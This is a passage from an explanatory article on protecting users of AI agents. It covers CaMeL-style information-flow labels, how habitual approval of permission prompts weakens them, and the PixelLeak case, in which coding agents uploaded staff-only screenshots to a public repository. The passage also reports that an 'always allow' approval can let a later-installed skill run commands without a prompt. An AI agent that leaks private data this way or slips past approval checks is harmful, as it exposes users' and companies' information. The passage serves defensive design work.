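Inferring who may read an email from its addresses works well for the finance director's email because it went only to Ruth. It works less well when other people already know what an email contains. Suppose a colleague emails Ruth that Owen's contract runs until June. The label allows only Ruth and the colleague to read this copy of the fact. It doesn't record who already knows the fact, so the agent can't repeat it to Owen, even though he signed the contract.

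Files, web pages and database records often have no list of recipients, so someone has to choose default labels for them. Someone also has to write the policies, and Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that CaMeL needs users to specify and maintain them. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he has trouble thinking through such policies himself.

Combining labels can block ordinary work. A report based on several customers' messages couldn't go to any of those customers, as under a Chinese Wall rule. A careful summary might contain nothing private, but the software can't verify that, so it keeps the strictest restrictions. Someone could review the report and release it, but that brings back some of the work the agent was supposed to save.

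Labels can be too weak as well as too strict, because combining two harmless labels gives another harmless label. In the expense report that revealed a job search, if the manager may see the restaurant charge, the lunch in the calendar and the contact's profession, the manager may also see whatever the agent concludes from them. If the agent also used the user's search history, and only the user may read that history, the software would refuse to send the report. That would protect the user here, but in TOP-Bench each clue comes with information the task needs, so the same restriction could block the whole task.

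### What an approval prompt leaves out

The software can prompt the user to decide unclear cases. A typical prompt for Ruth's event would show the tool, title, time, guest and description, but it wouldn't show that the sentence about Leeds came from a message the director had sent only to her.

Flow labels could add the missing information to the prompt, which could read, "This description uses a message that only you and the finance director can read. Send it to Owen?" Ruth could answer that without recalling the message. The software could also skip the question when every recipient is an allowed reader, so she would see fewer prompts and have more reason to read each one. But if she often mixes material from several people, the strict labels would produce many false alarms, and she might start approving those out of habit too.

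Even experts make mistakes. Willison cites Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a phishing attack while jet-lagged. Some approvals also last longer than users expect. Gandhi and colleagues note that if a user has chosen "always allow" for a command, a skill installed later can have the agent run that command without asking again. They also point out that approving two skills doesn't mean approving every transfer of data between them.

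Anthropic's August 2026 test suggests that habit is a serious problem. About 910 of the 1,053 developers let the dangerous command through. Claude Code's automatic approval mode, in which software decides which actions can run without asking, would have let through about 116 of 1,053 at its measured rate.

That is a strong argument for Anthropic's decision to make automatic approval the default on most Claude Code plans. A prompt that nearly everyone accepts offers little protection and still interrupts their work. Developers who read each request carefully may do better than average, so they have a reason to keep approving by hand.

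However, the test used an obviously dangerous command, and many leaks look like normal work. The coding agents behind PixelLeak only created repositories and uploaded images, neither of which is destructive. A flow label would have addressed the problem, which was that screenshots only company staff could read went into a repository anyone could read. To use such a label, the software would have to follow each image from the private project through the agent's typed commands to the upload.
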